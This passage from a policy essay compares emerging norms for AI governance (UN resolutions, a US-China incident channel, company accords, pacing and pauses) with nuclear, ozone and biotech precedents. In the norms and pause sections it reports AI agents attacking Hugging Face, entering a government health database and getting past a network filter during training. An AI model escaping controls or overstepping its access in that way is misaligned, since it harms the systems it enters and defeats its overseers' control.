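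The vote was therefore mostly about who shapes the UN's discussions and on whose terms, and it is little evidence of support for any rule on what developers may do. Russia's sponsorship probably mattered too, because Russia is at war with Ukraine. In 2024, by contrast, the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI without a vote, and then a Chinese one on access and cooperation that 140 countries supported. The full Assembly is due to vote on the Russian text in December.

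### The incident channel and the White House accord

The United States and China have reached a much narrower agreement. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

Governments can set up a crisis hotline without sharing a norm. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, while they were building missiles to use against each other, because neither wanted a war by mistake. An AI agent that accidentally enters a foreign government's network could look like a deliberate attack, and both sides would benefit from a quick explanation.

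The two governments were to hold their next exchange by November. According to the American government, Trump and Xi discussed human control over autonomous weapons when they met in Shenzhen that month, but a discussion commits neither of them. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had gone further on a narrower point, publicly affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

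At home, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it, but Trump called it "morally binding", which is close to the definition of a norm. His government evidently accepts that companies ought to check their systems, but it objects to an international body deciding whether they have done so.

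### Five norms compared with conduct

Human control is the norm with the widest support. The 22 leaders say that AI must always remain under human direction and oversight, and no government argues the opposite. Practice falls short of this norm, but the violations are unusual in that no company chose to let its agents attack anyone. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the UN's scientific panel blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity and said that safeguards were not keeping up with the systems' abilities. Chayes and Chayes similarly traced many treaty breaches to a lack of capacity. Agreeing that people should stay in control does not provide the technical means to ensure it. The panel suggested several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on agents' tools, records of their activity and a way to cut them off.

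Most leading companies also accept *testing before release*, and EU law now requires it for the most capable models. Companies have kept this promise unevenly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before it published a safety report, and sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitment. Google said that it was honouring its commitments, so the dispute was about how the norm applied. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which exposed a larger gap in the norm. A company can comply fully with a rule about release and still cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent while it is testing a model.

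*Incident reporting* has support from the 22 leaders, EU law and, since January 2026, a California law. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's disclosure in July covered breaches going back to April. In September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. Victims are still an important source of this information, but they can't report incidents they don't notice.

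The norm against *dangerous uses* is strongest where an older ban already exists. Biological weapons have hardly any defenders, so hardly anyone would defend using AI to make one. The major companies forbid such help in their terms of use and train their models to refuse it. People agree much less about military and police work. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A company can thus lose business for keeping to a norm, whereas the penalties that sustain the test ban fall on those who break it.

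*Pacing*, the idea that developers should slow down when safeguards fall behind, has the least support among governments. It is also the norm that Vermeer made a prediction about.

### A pause without agreement, and a pause after an incident

Vermeer argued in 2024 that a moratorium on AI research was "unlikely to succeed" unless people agreed on the risks it was meant to address. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Developers, including many who had signed it, ignored the letter. Vermeer thought a moratorium might succeed if an incident made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks. Even then, he expected success to depend on trusted organisations that could help people agree on norms and turn them into guidelines.

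Anthropic's record fits the first part of the prediction. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor and Transformer. In prisoner's dilemma terms, Anthropic did not want the sucker's payoff. It had made the promise alone, and nothing suggested that its rivals would stop if it did.

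In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended external tests of its models' hacking ability and some riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded by pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models, and later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

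These pauses were costly, and few people would have predicted them in 2023. But each company stopped only its own work and chose when to resume. A company whose agents escape has to repair its security whatever it thinks about the pace of AI development, and it may also fear lawsuits and regulators. The gene-splicing pause of 1974, by contrast, applied to every laboratory, including those where nothing had gone wrong.

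Some executives did ask for more. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that step, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

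The only step companies have committed to requires them to admit observers, not to slow down. The other two steps need partners. Companies near the front would also gain if everyone behind them had to wait, so their support for pacing is less convincing than it would be from a company that was catching up. Still, Amodei's position is consistent with the change in Anthropic's policy. He appears willing to slow down if others do, and he can't make that promise until they make theirs.

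The incident made some developers restrain themselves but did not produce a common pause. One reason is that people agree on what happened but not on what it means. The UN panel saw the attack as a sign that agents could learn to understand safety limits and get around them, though it did not predict a catastrophic loss of control. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, blamed the company's managers. Joelle Barral, a member of the panel who works for Google DeepMind, said that spreading fear did no good. Better security is enough if the managers were at fault, but it may not be if agents in general are becoming harder to control.

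Vermeer's last condition also remains unmet. The UN panel is the most obvious candidate for an organisation that many countries could trust, but the United States voted against it. He suggested American bodies such as the National Academies, which organised the scientific discussions on genetic engineering. Such bodies might have more influence over American companies than any international committee.

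### Where the analogies break

Controls on advanced AI are more practical before a model exists than after its release. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which are much easier to find than a file. Unlike uranium, which nuclear inspectors can weigh, a finished model is a file that anyone who steals or downloads it can copy without taking it away from its owner. In this respect, AI resembles encryption software, whose spread American officials could slow but not stop.

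Vermeer sketches three possible futures that depend largely on this difference:

- If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might work. It would have to assure other countries that they could share the benefits without building their own leading models.
- If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to engineers and companies, as they did with the internet.
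- If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, aggressive controls could fail as the encryption controls did. Vermeer would then rely more on the genetic engineering model, in which scientists and trusted institutions write guidelines together.

Parts of the first and third futures already coexist. Only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, but other developers release cheaper ones that anyone can download, and many of those now surpass GPT-4. A rule for the most expensive systems would help until cheaper ones caught up, and nobody knows how long that would take.

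Governments owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated about, and Vermeer notes that private parties had little say. With AI, the companies know far more than most governments about what their systems can do. Several of these companies addressed the Security Council in September, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes G7 leaders inviting AI executives to join them in France. Officials need the companies' knowledge, just as the ozone treaty's panels needed engineers from the chemical industry. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while a limit on advanced AI would affect almost all of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

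Diplomacy is also slow compared with the technology. Nearly ten months separate the first two sessions of the Global Dialogue. A Microsoft executive told the Security Council in November that half of newly discovered security weaknesses now lead to a working attack in less than a day, EconoTimes reports. A fixed numerical limit in a treaty may be obsolete before the treaty takes effect. The Montreal Protocol's method of adjusting limits without a new ratification would suit AI better than the test ban's requirement that 44 listed states ratify it before it takes effect.

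The danger itself is also in dispute. Vermeer observes that officials could describe a nuclear war in detail, whereas scenarios of an AI catastrophe were vaguer and less useful for making policy. Photographs of Hiroshima gave the public a fear of nuclear weapons that AI may never inspire. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* agrees that AI has no equivalent of Hiroshima, but calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings persuaded leaders to stop proliferation. The dates support this, since the superpowers rejected each other's plans for international control in 1946 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later. An AI disaster might therefore change public opinion quickly but still leave governments arguing for decades about what to do.

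### A universal treaty, a small group or many layers

The Turkish proposal for a UN convention would give every country a say. People everywhere could suffer from a dangerous system, and governments that help to write a rule may be more willing to keep it. But a convention would take years, and the American government rejects the idea outright. Negotiators could win more signatures by weakening the text, as successive AI summits did, or could proceed without the United States and China, as supporters of the mine ban did. The mine ban worked for a time without them because many other countries owned mines. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so a strict treaty without those two countries would restrain very little advanced development.

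A small group of leading powers could move faster and would include the actors able to break the norm. The nearest precedent is nuclear governance, in which countries that have a powerful technology limit its spread and agree on norms for its use. Pakistan fears this kind of arrangement. Non-nuclear states accepted the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy, and countries without advanced AI will probably want access to it on similar terms. The Russian draft's passages on technology sharing were therefore more relevant to safety than they may have looked.

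Verification would be difficult even between two countries. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is training might also learn how the model works or how to steal it. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in many arms races. American and Chinese negotiators would need a method that reveals little beyond whether a training run exceeds an agreed limit. The sensor that recognised banned missiles without exposing the design of permitted ones shows that such methods can exist, but engineers had to design it for one particular treaty.

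The existing arrangements are partial: company promises, the White House accord, European and state laws, the UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the US-China channel. Scholars call such a set of overlapping institutions a *regime complex*. It does not require everyone to agree on everything, and one institution can make progress while another is stuck, but their rules may conflict or leave gaps. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers managing this fragmentation essential and cites the internet, where the United States, Europe and China regulate so differently that their disagreements have spread into the election of UN officials. The Second Committee's quarrel over which UN process should discuss which topics looks like an early case of the same problem.

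Layered rules are the most realistic of the three for now, mainly because they do not depend on an agreement that the United States refuses to make. But no layer yet lets the American and Chinese governments check each other's most advanced development, so each has a reason to keep going. They could start with the incident channel. If they reported serious incidents to each other and found the reports accurate, they would have some basis for a limit that both could verify. Such a limit could take effect only once both had ratified it, much as the Montreal Protocol waited for enough large consumers to join. Neither government has offered one.
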